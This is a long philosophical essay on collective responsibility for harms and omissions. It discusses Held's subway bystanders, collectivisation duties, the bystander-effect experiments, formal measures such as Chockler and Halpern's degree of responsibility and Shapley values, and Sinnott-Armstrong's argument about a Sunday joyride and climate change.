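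A stricter definition avoids this. Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, imagines a father who says, "We refrained as a family from buying a car." His son objects that the father had decided against it on his own. Bentzen therefore says that a group does not refrain from an action if a smaller group within it has already blocked that action. This fits the family, but when neither worker presses, each of them alone blocks the pair's action. On Bentzen's definition, then, the pair does not refrain either, and nobody omits to avert the explosion. The plain definition describes the workers better, because Bentzen's treats two people who each block an action like a family in which one member has a veto.

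### What the workers knew and owed

The derivation uses only the choices and their outcomes, so it would be the same if A and B were visitors who had no idea what the buttons did. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) explains that the distinction between seeing to something and doing so knowingly also applies to agents' abilities. The pair had the power to avert the explosion, but neither worker could have known, while pressing, that the other was pressing too. Each did know how to press a button. That matters if, as *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) suggests, people who don't know how to fulfil an obligation should in principle be excused.

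Duty is also missing. A and B were in charge of preventing accidents, and without that fact it would be much harder to blame them for reading. The logic of refraining does help to identify which duties they could have had. Van Berkel and Lyon formalise one reading of "ought implies can", on which people can have a duty only if they can refrain from fulfilling it. Neither worker could refrain from averting the explosion, so on this reading neither had a duty to avert it. But each could have had a duty to press, and the pair could have had a duty to avert the explosion.

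The formulas also leave out what A could expect of B. B has the same two choices whether B is reliable or hopelessly lazy, so the pair refrains in either case. But A has a strong reason to press if B will probably press too, and hardly any if A knows that B never does.

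## Bystanders who could have organised a rescue

In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held argues that it can, using a case in which seven strangers are riding in a subway car. The second smallest pushes the smallest to the floor, then beats and strangles the victim in full view of the other five. They do nothing, and within five minutes the victim is dead. None of the five could have subdued the attacker alone, but any two of them very probably could have, without serious injury to themselves.

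The two workers at the chemical plant knew what their job was, but nobody has given the passengers one. The rescue also needs only two of the five, and this changes the formal verdicts. If all five sit still:

- No passenger is counterfactually responsible, because the other four might have stayed seated whatever that passenger did.
- No passenger sees to the death, because two of the others might still have intervened.
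- Every passenger is a NESS cause. Any four who sit still guarantee the death, since the fifth can't win alone, but three who sit still do not guarantee it.

The death is therefore a responsibility gap on both of the logicians' definitions, although any of the ten possible pairs of passengers could have prevented it. Under Braham and van Hees's theory, individual passengers can still be responsible, since each is a cause, but only if it is reasonable to demand that a passenger take on a strangler before anyone else has moved. Most people wouldn't demand that, but they would expect somebody to speak up, which isn't possible in a game form whose only actions are intervening and sitting still.

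### Failing to become a group

Held used "random collection" to mean people who have some feature in common, such as being in the same subway car, but no special method of deciding things together. She thought such a collection could be responsible for doing nothing if a reasonable person would find the required action obvious and expect it to turn out well. The subway case meets both conditions. The passengers need to restrain the attacker, and how they divide the task hardly matters.

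In another of her examples, an injured person is bleeding and no bystander can manage the rescue alone. It is not obvious what to do, and the bystanders argue about how to help until the victim dies. Held considered them responsible for failing to form a group that could decide what to do. They can be responsible for this even if none of them is responsible for failing to do what an organised group should have done, because it can be obvious that a plan is needed even when it is unclear what the plan should be.

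Larry May, in 1990, and Torbjörn Tännsjö, in 2007, defended views similar to Held's. As Petersson explains in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility* (2007), all three deny that a group needs a common decision procedure before others can blame it, since its fault may be that it never adopted one. Tännsjö went further than Held by proposing that any set of people can count as an agent, whose action and attitudes are the sums of its members' actions and attitudes. He also compared collective responsibility to strict liability, under which someone must answer for damage they caused even if they were not at fault, and concluded that sanctions against whole nations may be fair.

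Petersson rejects both proposals. Knowing what every member wants doesn't tell us what the group will do unless we also know whether it decides by majority, by unanimity or by one person's choice, and a crowd has no such rule. If any set of people can be guilty, we also have no way to limit who belongs to the guilty set. Strict liability doesn't help, because the law uses it mainly to compensate victims and prevent harm. A government might justify sanctions against a nation on those grounds without showing that the nation deserved blame.

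### The passenger who asked for help

These criticisms rest on a general objection to Held. Blame is for something an agent did or failed to do, and a crowd of strangers doesn't seem to be an agent. David Copp objected to May that a collective can't be responsible for failing to act unless it has whatever collective action requires.

Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, adds a difficulty about how a group's responsibility extends to its members. Suppose one passenger calls the police and then asks aloud whether anyone will help her stop the attack. The others avoid her eyes. Held thought that if a random collection is responsible for a failure, so is every member, though perhaps to very different degrees. But this passenger seems to deserve no blame. Nor can we simply leave her out of the group that failed, because the others should have acted *with* her.

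The formal definitions match Schmid's view on both points. If the willing passenger also steps forward and the other four stay seated, she is not a NESS cause of the death, because their inaction guarantees it whatever she does. But she still belongs to four of the pairs that could have prevented it.

Schmid concludes that a group can be responsible without every member being responsible. On his account, the failure is the group's own because its members are jointly aware, in the first person plural, of what "we" are doing or failing to do. If the passengers are jointly aware of the assault, the failure belongs to all of them, but the blame falls on those who refused. Someone who doubts that crowds are agents may ask whether this joint awareness is more than five people each knowing what is happening and knowing that the others know.

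Sara Rachel Chant instead gives up the requirement of agency. In her example, three people hold one another at gunpoint while a child nearby is dying of thirst. They could save the child if each gave up a last sip of water, but nobody can safely lower a gun. Chant holds the three responsible as a collection but not individually. Schmid replies that she still has to explain what makes the failure theirs. The natural answer is that they chose to threaten one another, but then each of them is individually responsible for that choice.

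### A weaker kind of agent

Petersson accepts that responsibility requires agency, but sets a low standard for agency. When people say that an acid acts on a metal, they credit the acid with a causal power without saying what gives it that power. People can think of a group in the same way, as a single unit with powers of its own. A group's failure is a joint omission only if thoughts of this kind explain, in the right way, how its members behaved. The members need neither a decision procedure nor the intentions about one another's intentions that philosophers such as Michael Bratman include in their accounts of acting together.

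To test the idea, Petersson imagines that two people could have freed someone trapped under a girder by lifting together, and that the victim died because they didn't. The verdict depends on why:

- If they had no way to communicate and so could not coordinate, nobody is to blame.
- If one or both refused to consider what they could do together, each person who refused is individually responsible for the consequences.
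- If both agreed that a sudden pull would work but argued about whether to pull on "three" or on "ten" until the victim died, the pair may be responsible as a group.

On this account, whether the passengers in Held's subway car are responsible as a group depends on what they were thinking. If each simply looked away, they are responsible only as individuals. The account gives a better criterion than Tännsjö's for who belongs to the group, but it allows people to avoid group responsibility by never thinking about the group.

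The second verdict also brings back the problem of the two buttons. If both people refuse to cooperate, each can say that an appeal to the other would have failed and the victim would have died anyway. Petersson answers with Donald Regan's principle that each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating. For Petersson, this means that we are never entitled to treat other people's unwillingness as a fixed fact. That rules out the excuse when nobody has asked for help, but it would be unfair to apply the same reasoning to the passenger who asked and got no answer.

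### A duty to ask

Others keep the ordinary standard of agency and conclude that the crowd itself has no duty. Stephanie Collins, in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), argues that only moral agents can have duties to act, and that their duties can't exceed what they are able to do. The first condition excludes the crowd, and the second seems to excuse each individual, who can't carry out the rescue alone. But each individual can take steps towards forming a group that could carry it out. Collins calls the duty to take such steps a *collectivisation duty*. Once the group exists, it has a duty to act.

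Holly Lawford-Smith defends the same kind of duty. She imagines three friends who come across a broken-down car that they could move only by pushing together. Two of them dislike the driver and sit down by the road. It would be pointless for the third to push alone, so that person's duty to push depends on what the others do. But a person can show willingness alone, perhaps just by nodding when someone raises an eyebrow. A critic may say that signalling is equally pointless if nobody will respond. Lawford-Smith answers that signalling takes so little effort that people will seldom have an excuse for not doing it. She concedes that signalling may not be enough, since willing passengers might still disagree about who should go nearest to the attacker.

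She also accepts two unwelcome consequences. The first is that if twenty witnesses let someone die, we can criticise them only for failing in their individual duties to organise. This is less troubling than it sounds, because failing to ring for an ambulance is only a failure to press a few keys, but it can be a terrible thing to do because of what is at stake. The second is that we can't call the death avoidable, because no agent had control over it. This concession seems unnecessary, since some combinations of the witnesses' actions would have saved the victim, whether or not the witnesses form an agent.

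In *Collective Duties of Beneficence*, Igneski argues that unorganised people can have a duty as a group to prevent a harm if they can prevent it and know this, or should. On this view, their individual duties follow from the group's, rather than the reverse.

In a case from Collins's 2019 book *Group Duties*, two people on a beach see a swimmer drowning and can't talk to each other. They will probably save the swimmer if both start a rescue. They may also succeed if both try to call the emergency services, since one has a phone and the other knows the number, but this is less likely to work. If they choose differently, the swimmer drowns. Obviously both should start the rescue. But if each has only a duty to fit in with the other, each should start a rescue if the other does and try to call if the other does, which doesn't tell them which to choose. They can decide by *team reasoning*, in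 which each asks what *we* should do and then does their own part. Blomberg and Petersson (2020), in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, connect this kind of reasoning with the obligation that Held's passengers seem to have. Team reasoning gives the two bathers a reason to think of the duty as "ours". It is harder to establish whether the duty then belongs to a group or to two people who each reason about a group, and Collins tries to explain such reasoning in individual terms.

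### When not acting counts as a failure

Held's critics mostly ask who is to blame. There is an earlier question, since any set of people fails to do countless things together, and most of these are not failures in any interesting sense. Schwenkenbecher (2022), in *Collective inaction, omission, and non-action*, uses *non-action* for everything that people don't do, *omission* for what they intentionally don't do, and *inaction* for unintended non-action that we can attribute to them. A group's not doing something is collective inaction if:

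1. the action or outcome required two or more people;
2. it was collectively feasible at the time;
3. each member had sufficient reason to contribute, or others reasonably expected the members to bring it about;
4. the members did not jointly intend that it should not happen.

A reason is sufficient if the person has no stronger reason against acting. A result is feasible only if there is a significant chance that some combination of actions, each possible for the person who would take it, would produce that result. The people need not be able to communicate or even know of one another. Their unwillingness to act doesn't make the result infeasible, since otherwise any group could excuse itself by not caring.

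Held's passengers meet all four conditions even if each of them deliberately stayed seated, provided they had no intention about what the five should do together. Schwenkenbecher would call this a collective omission only if their intentions were about the group's action. Unlike Petersson's test, hers therefore applies to passengers who never thought of themselves as a group.

In Schwenkenbecher's main example, only one person is at fault. Two sisters, Mona and Hannah, are at a family Christmas dinner where there is good reason for them to sing a duet. Hannah sings her part, but it never occurs to Mona to join in. Schwenkenbecher says that *together* they failed to sing the duet, although Hannah did not fail to sing her part. This sounds odd, but so does saying that Mona alone failed to sing a duet, which nobody can do alone. By the same reasoning, the passenger who asked for help belongs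 to a group that failed, which implies nothing about whether she did anything wrong. By contrast, two neighbours who each neglect their own hedges have not failed to do anything together.

### Emissions and measles

Under the wide notion of feasibility, too many cases may count as collective failures. Schwenkenbecher gives the example of herself, King Charles III and a Fijian rugby player, who could perhaps perform a dance routine together online. They are not failing to do so, because they have no reason to dance with one another in particular and nobody expects them to. If the members of a large, dispersed population really lacked the ability or the opportunity to produce a result, they did not fail collectively either.

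She applies the test to the gap between the cuts in greenhouse gas emissions that countries have promised and those needed to limit warming to 2 °C. Closing the gap is feasible, because governments, companies and individuals could do it together. She concludes that the gap is a collective failure of this very large set of agents if people can have sufficient reason to contribute even when their own contribution makes no difference. That is a substantial condition, and much of the debate over individual emissions is about whether anyone has such a reason.

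Her other example is the loss of herd immunity, which protects people who can't be vaccinated when enough others are. Herd immunity to measles requires about 95% coverage. In 2017, after vaccination rates had fallen, measles cases in Europe rose by 400%. Parents who refused the vaccine did so deliberately, but most were worried about side effects or government interference and did not aim to destroy herd immunity. Schwenkenbecher therefore thinks their individual omissions produced a collective *inaction*, and she attributes it to everyone who could have been vaccinated, including the majority who were. One might instead attribute it to those who refused, since they could have supplied the missing coverage without anyone else doing more.

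She replies that this confuses identifying a failure with deciding who is to blame for it, and she leaves the second question open. Blaming a group would require showing that its members' reasons were strong enough to amount to an obligation, all things considered, and deciding whether the blame falls on the group, the individuals or both. Members of a group that failed need not be equally blameworthy, or blameworthy at all. Separating failure from blame makes her account easier to accept, but a vaccinated person who hears that "we" failed learns little about what anyone should have done differently.

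Doan, in *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency*, doubts that rescue cases can guide us on problems like climate change. In the usual examples, the victims are helpless, the bystanders had no part in causing the danger, and one safe action would end it. People who worry about climate change are already contributing to it, may suffer from it themselves, and have no single obvious remedy. If responsibility required an obvious remedy, as Held's conditions suggest, it would disappear in the cases where people most need to look for one together. Held's example of the quarrelling bystanders partly answers this, since she blamed them for not forming a group that could decide what to do. But it must still be clear to them that such a group could help.

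### Why people help less in company

Psychologists have instead studied how the presence of others affects what witnesses do. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané published *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, which reported an experiment with students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. One speaker mentioned being prone to seizures, and later seemed to have one and begged for help. Every voice except the student's own was a recording. Darley and Latané varied how many other people each student believed were listening, and recorded whether and how quickly the student went for help.

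| Other listeners | Participants | Went for help before the seizure ended | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| one | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Darley and Latané explained the *bystander effect* partly by diffusion of responsibility: each person feels less pressure to act when others could act instead. Many of the students in their study who did not go for help had trembling hands and seemed more upset than those who did, so Darley and Latané did not consider them indifferent.

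A victim is not necessarily worse off when each bystander is less likely to help. If five listeners each had an independent 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.69<sup>5</sup>, or about 84%, which is almost the same as the chance that a lone listener would act.

In 2020, Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present. In 2019, Lasse Liebst and colleagues analysed the behaviour of 764 bystanders in recordings of 81 violent incidents in Copenhagen. Each individual was less likely to intervene as the number of bystanders grew, but that number mattered less than whether the individual already knew someone in the conflict.

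None of this shows that bystanders in a crowd have a weaker duty to help. In the emergency the students believed they were hearing, any listener could have fetched help alone. If nobody had done so, each listener would have been counterfactually responsible, whether there was one or five. Logicians also use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for such cases, but in their sense it does not make anyone less responsible.

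Other people's presence can give a person less reason to act. If someone has clearly called an ambulance already, a second call may achieve nothing. But the students couldn't tell whether anyone else had gone for help, and an unnecessary report would have taken very little effort. When the researchers asked them afterwards, they said that the other listeners had made no difference to what they did, so they were not claiming that the others' presence weakened their duty. The effect may still matter to how much they are to blame, since hesitation that most people would share could partly excuse them for failing in a duty that was no weaker.

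If duties did weaken along with the feeling of responsibility, people in danger would have the least claim on each bystander where the most help was available. In the subway car, the presence of another bystander can even create a duty. A single passenger has no duty to take on the strangler, because the attempt would fail. A passenger can have a duty to organise a rescue only if there is another passenger to ask.

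## An election won by eleven votes to none

Eleven people vote by secret ballot between Mr B and Mr G. A simple majority decides, and all eleven choose Mr B. Chockler and Halpern use this election to argue that responsibility comes in degrees, since each voter seems less responsible for a victory by 11 to 0 than for one by 6 to 5. To make blame possible, suppose that Mr B is corrupt and that the voters had every reason to know it.

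Neither of the logicians' definitions distinguishes a result of 11 to 0 from one of 6 to 5. As with the panel of three judges, no single voter is counterfactually responsible for the victory or sees to it, because the definitions let the other ten votes vary, and those ten could have elected or defeated Mr B whatever that voter did. The NESS condition counts everyone who voted for Mr B as a cause of his victory in both elections.

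Nick (2021), in *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?*, defends that last verdict and extends it to non-voters, if there are enough of them to have changed the result. Nick adds that surplus votes can also matter because a politician who wins by a landslide can claim a stronger mandate. Any one of the eleven could have prevented a *unanimous* victory, so each is counterfactually responsible for the unanimity, though the main complaint is presumably that Mr B won at all.

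### How many votes would have to change

Chockler and Halpern's *degree of responsibility* measures how far a voter was from being decisive. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on a given action. The action's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1) if it is a cause of the outcome and 0 otherwise.

If Mr B wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch to Mr G before any remaining vote for Mr B became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If Mr B wins 6 to 5, *k* is 0 for each of the six who voted for him, so each has a degree of 1, and the five who voted for Mr G have a degree of 0.

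The sum of these degrees varies between elections. It is 11/6 in the first election, 6 in the second, and just under 2 in a unanimous vote of 1,001 people, each of whom has a degree of 1/501. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that the degree is a number between 0 and 1 but "does not act like probability at all".

The measure has the surprising result that the factories on the river are more responsible when they dump less. If each dumps 20 kg, either load alone would kill the fish, and each factory has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If each dumps 10 kg, the fish die only because both dump, so either factory could have saved them by holding back, and each has a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

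Chockler and Halpern also consider two people who dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999 pounds, and the porch collapses. It would have held either load alone, so both people have a degree of 1 under the definition (the paper gives 1/2, apparently by mistake), though many people would blame the first person more. They suggest dividing the weight of a person's own action by that weight plus the weight of the other changes needed. This leaves both degrees at 1 in the porch case, where no other change is needed, but it helps when each contribution is enough alone. For example, if two companies dump 100 kg and 60 kg into a river where 50 kg is lethal, their weighted degrees are 5/8 and 3/8.

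All this assumes that the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of *blame* as her average degree of responsibility over the situations she thought possible before acting. Suppose a voter for Mr B thought a result of 11 to 0 and one of 6 to 5 equally likely. Her degree of blame is ½ × 1/6 + ½ × 1, or 7/12, whatever the actual count. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, his degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0. But if each thinks they are all equally likely to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

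### Eleven equal shares

Another method fixes the total in advance and divides it among the voters. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. If the eleven voters desert Mr B one at a time, in random order, he still wins after five desertions but loses after the sixth, so the sixth voter gets all the credit for stopping him. Every voter is equally likely to be sixth, so each receives 1/11 on average, which is the voter's *Shapley value*.

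In general, let *v*(C) be 1 if group C could have prevented the outcome and 0 if it could not, and let *n* be the number of agents. The Shapley value of agent *i* is

Σ [|C|! (*n* − |C| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(C ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(C)],

where the sum covers every group C that does not contain *i*, and |C| is the number of its members. In the election, the last bracket is 1 only if C has exactly five members. The other ten voters form 252 such groups, each with a weight of 1/2,772, and 252/2,772 is 1/11.

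The results of this method, which *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* uses, depend on which verdicts about groups it starts from. One option is to hold everyone else's vote fixed and ask which groups of voters could have reversed the result. The shares then compare with Chockler and Halpern's degrees as follows:

| Result | Degree of each winning voter | Sum of degrees | Shapley value of each winning voter | Sum of Shapley values |
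|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 0 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 | 1 |
| 7 to 4 | 1/2 | 7/2 | 1/7 | 1 |
| 6 to 5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1 |

(For the vote of 7 to 4, Baier and colleagues print a share of 1/4, but their definition gives 1/7.)

The other option is to ask which groups could have prevented the victory whatever the rest did. Any six voters could have, however they actually voted. Each of the eleven voters then receives 1/11, even the five who vote against Mr B when he wins 6 to 5. That is reasonable as a measure of power, but nobody would blame those five.

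Baier and colleagues object that Chockler and Halpern's degree depends only on the size of the smallest group through which an agent could have prevented the outcome, not on how many such groups there are. In Baier and colleagues' framework, the degree would be 1/2 for each of the three salsa dancers, since each belongs to a pair that could have met the rules. Ann's Shapley value is higher because she belongs to two such pairs, while each man belongs to only one.

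Chockler and Halpern intend their degree of responsibility to be comparable across cases, whereas Baier and colleagues intend their values only for comparing agents within a single case. The rise from 1/11 to 1/6 in the table therefore means only that fewer people share the total, not that a voter is more responsible at 6 to 5.

### Fishermen who could have agreed

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner 2018) reduces an agent's blame according to the cost of avoiding the harm. Suppose an alternative would have lowered the probability of the harm by δ but cost the agent *c* more than what he did. His blame relative to that alternative is δ × (*N* − *c*)/*N*, where a larger *N* makes costs matter less. His overall degree of blame is the highest that any alternative yields. Someone who could have saved a stranger only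 by dying in his place may deserve hardly any blame, even though δ is 1.

The formula works poorly when many people act. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each is almost certain that ten others will, so he overfishes too. Each correctly believes that holding back would make almost no difference, so the formula gives each a degree of blame close to 0, although together they have wiped out the fish.

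Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the group. They ask how much the fishermen could have lowered the probability of disaster by coordinating, perhaps with sensors that monitor each catch, and what this would have cost. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination is prohibitively expensive and the group has little blame. If it would have been cheap and effective, the group's blame is close to 1. They then divide this blame by the Shapley value, which Young showed in 1985 to be the only rule that satisfies three conditions:

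- Efficiency: the individual degrees add up to the blame of the full group.
- Symmetry: giving the agents different names changes nothing.
- Strong Monotonicity: if an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one situation as in another, the agent's own degree is at least as high.

If all 100 fishermen are in the same position, each has a degree of responsibility of at most 1/100. Chockler and Halpern's degree would be 1/91, because 90 others would have to stop overfishing before one more could save the fish by stopping too.

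The shares of blame need not be equal. In another example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that all of them think should pass, but five vote no. One of the five thought each colleague was 60% likely to vote yes. She also thought that members could make one another more likely to vote yes by applying pressure, and that changing her vote would cost her 2,000 units. Given these beliefs, the group's degree of blame is about 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500 units, her degree would be 0.120 and the group's would be the same. If she had thought pressure less effective, the group's would fall to 0.317, but hers would rise slightly, to 0.079, because her vote would have mattered more. A member who held the original beliefs and voted yes would still have a degree of 0.022, since she too could have put pressure on the others.

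### Dividing only what was avoidable

Some harms might have happened even if everyone had done their best. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two autonomous vehicles that approach a junction in snow. Neither brakes, and they collide. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so the chance of a collision would still have been 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. Mu and Najib exclude this 0.12 and divide responsibility only for the remaining 0.88.

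To do so, they calculate the probability of a collision for each set of vehicles that drives on while the rest brake:

- neither drives on: 0.12;
- only the first drives on: 0.6;
- only the second drives on: 0.2;
- both drive on: 1.

The first vehicle adds 0.48 to the probability if the other brakes and 0.8 if the other drives on, which averages 0.64. The second adds 0.08 or 0.4, which averages 0.24. The first gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. This is a sensible measure of what each could have done at the junction, but it gives a vehicle a smaller share for being less able to stop. As with the lorry driver who followed too closely, the model begins too late to include the decision to send such a vehicle out in the snow, so no one is blamed for it.

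If both vehicles brake and still collide, Mu and Najib's method gives each a degree of 0. The election involves no chance, and the method gives each of the eleven voters 1/11, as before. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) also grades the responsibility of groups, but by how far their movements restrict the options of another agent in the same space.

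Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, also measure responsibility in units of probability, but they do not let agents excuse themselves by predicting what others will do. In one of their examples, someone throws a stone at a window without knowing whether another person has already broken it. They hold the thrower fully responsible because the throw might have made the difference. By the same reasoning, a voter for Mr B could not use the excuse that Mr B was going to win anyway, and a fisherman could not use the excuse that he expected everyone else to overfish. Heitzig and Hiller compared several measures and found none clearly better than the rest.

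### Whether sharing makes the portions smaller

In his 1985 article *Sharing Responsibility*, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman held that someone who is responsible for an outcome together with others need not be less responsible than someone who brought it about alone. He rejected the idea that responsibility is a fixed total divided equally among people, so that each share shrinks as the group grows. Robert Nozick had made a similar point in 1974, when he denied that responsibility is like a bucket with less left in it after each person takes some.

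The snipers illustrate the view. A second sniper firing at the same moment changes nothing about the first sniper's choice, knowledge or aim, so it is hard to see why it should halve his responsibility. If it did, people planning a murder could reduce their guilt by recruiting more murderers. Heitzig and Hiller cite the legal theory of complicity in support of the intuition that each of two shooters is more than half as responsible as a lone shooter. Anyone who accepts this must either let the pair's total exceed 100% or stop adding individual degrees of responsibility together.

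Praise raises the same issue. Nick recalls a case of Derek Parfit's in which the weight of four people on a platform is enough to lift a hundred others out of a flooding well. If a fifth person steps on, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2 for each of the first four, and an equal share falls from 1/4 to 1/5. But the hundred people have no reason to be less grateful to those four.

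One argument for reduction is that compensation does have a fixed total. If two people throw rocks and break a bottle worth $100, its owner should receive $100, not $200. Yet Chockler and Halpern cite a principle of American tort law that a second wrongdoer does not reduce the first one's responsibility. Under *joint and several liability*, the owner can recover the whole $100 from one thrower if the other has no money. The thrower who pays can then try to recover part of it from the other. Friedenberg and Halpern reply that the law has aims besides measuring blame. If so, the way it divides compensation is not evidence that blame is divided too.

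A better argument for reducing each voter's blame appeals to control. One voter among eleven could do little to stop Mr B, and that seems a reason to blame each of them less. But a voter can share the blame with others and still have control over the result. At 6 to 5, each winning voter shares responsibility with five others, yet any of the six could have defeated Mr B by voting differently. Someone who thinks that blame should depend on control therefore has no reason to divide it among the six, and will want a measure like Chockler and Halpern's, which gives each of them a degree of responsibility of 1.

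Zimmerman could accept Baier and colleagues' numbers as proportions. A share of 1/11 for each of the eleven voters would then mean that they are equally responsible, but not how responsible each one is. He could not accept Efficiency as a general principle about blame. David Cooper, who defended collective blame in 1968, would apparently reject Efficiency for a different reason. According to Friedenberg and Halpern, he compared a group's fault to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients, so no ingredient contributes a specific part of it.

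### What yes-or-no verdicts lose and keep

A binary logic cannot rank individuals by responsibility, and Baier and colleagues see this as a serious limitation, because people and courts usually want to hold individuals responsible. But its verdicts on groups contain more information than its verdicts on individuals. When the vote is 11 to 0, any six voters form a smallest group that sees to Mr B's victory, and there are 462 such groups. When it is 6 to 5, the only such group is the six people who voted for him.

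Binary verdicts are also easier to use in proofs, because they are ordinary statements. They also allow exact questions about institutions. For example, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) studies whether one can design decision procedures that never leave two agents responsible for the same outcome. If responsibility came in degrees, someone would first have to decide how small a degree counts as none.

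A logic can grade responsibility and still have a proof system. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (Cao and Naumov 2019) adds a cost to Naumov and Tao's blame operator. B<sub>C</sub><sup>s</sup>φ means that φ is true and group C could have prevented it at a total cost of at most *s*. Such a statement is still either true or false, and the axioms are those of the binary logic with costs attached. For example, when two groups with no member in common combine to prevent two things, their costs add up. Cao and Naumov prove that this system, like the binary one, is complete.

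Their main example is the death of a two-year-old girl in the Chinese city of Foshan in 2011, after a van hit her and eighteen people walked past. In their simplified version, helping costs a passer-by 1,000 yuan in medical bills, so each passer-by who could have saved her is blamable at that cost. The lower the cost of prevention, the stronger the case for blame. But grading blame by cost doesn't make any single voter in the election blamable, because no sacrifice by one voter could have guaranteed Mr B's defeat. If voting for Mr G costs each voter one unit, any six voters together are blamable at a cost of six.

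Binary logics do not necessarily save computing time. Baier and colleagues can check whether a given group is responsible, using a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, but they expect checking formulas in Naumov and Tao's logics to be much harder. Exact Shapley values are also slow to compute in general, because the formula sums over all groups of other agents, and the number of groups doubles with each new agent.

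### How people assign blame within a team

Psychologists have tested whether Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility describes how people judge one another. In *Spreading the Blame* (2010), Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado had each participant play a game with three computer players. All four counted the triangles in complex diagrams, and a rule turned their counts into a team result. The researchers assigned each participant to one of three rules and, after each round, asked how responsible each player was for the result. Participants' judgments varied with the rule, and Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted them better than the other models tested.

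Ro'i Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado followed this with *Finding Fault* (2012), which reports three experiments on blame when a team loses. They gave team members unequal roles. Two players were *complements* if both had to succeed for either to help the team, and *substitutes* if one success was enough. A player who failed generally received more blame if a complement had succeeded than if a substitute had. This makes sense because a failure wastes a complement's success, whereas a substitute's success makes up for the failure.

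The experiments also supported a refinement of Chockler and Halpern's measure. Participants seemed to care how many ways a player could have become decisive, as well as how few changes it would have taken. Suppose that a team wins only if A and at least one of B and C succeed, and that all three fail. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because each would have been decisive if one other player had succeeded. But for A, that player could have been either B or C, while for B and C it had to be A. People who count the ways will blame A most. The Shapley value also ranks A first, with 2/3 for A and 1/6 for each of the others.

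In a 2013 paper, *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, the same three researchers also considered how important a player seemed to the team before anyone had acted. A new experiment supported a model that combined this with how close the player came to being decisive. Such findings bear on which team members people blame more, but not on whether blame has a fixed total, because A would still come first if everyone's blame doubled.

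## A Sunday drive and a warming climate

Someone takes a gas-guzzling sport utility vehicle out on a Sunday, just for fun. The drive releases a little carbon dioxide, and emissions like these together cause floods, droughts and heat waves that kill people. Any six voters could have changed the result of the election won by eleven votes to none, but it would take many millions of drivers to change this outcome, and it is hard to see what difference one of them makes.

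One can ask whether the drive was wrong, and whether the driver is responsible for all the harm that climate change does or only for a small contribution to it. The answers can differ. Braham and van Hees contrast the joyride with a trip of the same length to take a wife in labour to hospital. Both trips contribute equally to the warming, but nobody would call the second wrong.

### The case for the driver

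Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, went through the moral principles that might forbid the drive and found none that he could defend. His main argument concerns harm:

1. The drive is wrong for harming others only if it causes harm to others.
2. It is not necessary for the harms of climate change, which will occur anyway.
3. It is not sufficient for them either, because they require emissions from a great many other people.
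4. An act that is neither necessary nor sufficient for a harm counts as a cause only if something singles it out, such as an intention to do harm or the fact that the act is unusual.
5. The driver does not intend to change the climate, and driving for pleasure is common.
6. So the drive does not cause the harm, and is not wrong for that reason.

To conclude that the driver isn't *responsible* for the harm either, we must also assume that people are responsible only for what they cause, which Sartorio denies.

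Step 4 rests on an example in which five people are pushing a car over a cliff with someone inside, though three would be enough, and a sixth joins in. The sixth push is neither necessary nor sufficient, but Sinnott-Armstrong counts it as a cause of the death because the sixth person intends harm and is doing something unusual. One objection, from course notes on *It's Not My Fault*, is that someone who joined in for the exercise, knowing what would happen to the passenger, would still be responsible. The NESS condition gives that result, because if any three of the six push hard enough to move the car, the sixth push is a cause whatever the pusher intends.

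Sinnott-Armstrong also separates warming from its effects. He argues that storms and floods are what hurt people, and that nobody can trace one to the drive, even if the drive warms the planet by a minute amount. He accepts that imperceptible harms are possible, as when someone fills a squirt gun by taking one drop of water from each of a thousand men dying of thirst. But he thinks the drive is more like pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood after torrential rain. This comparison is too favorable to the driver, because the rain would have caused the flood by itself, and human-made warming has no such separate cause. It consists entirely of the effects of emissions, many of which come from sources as small as one car.

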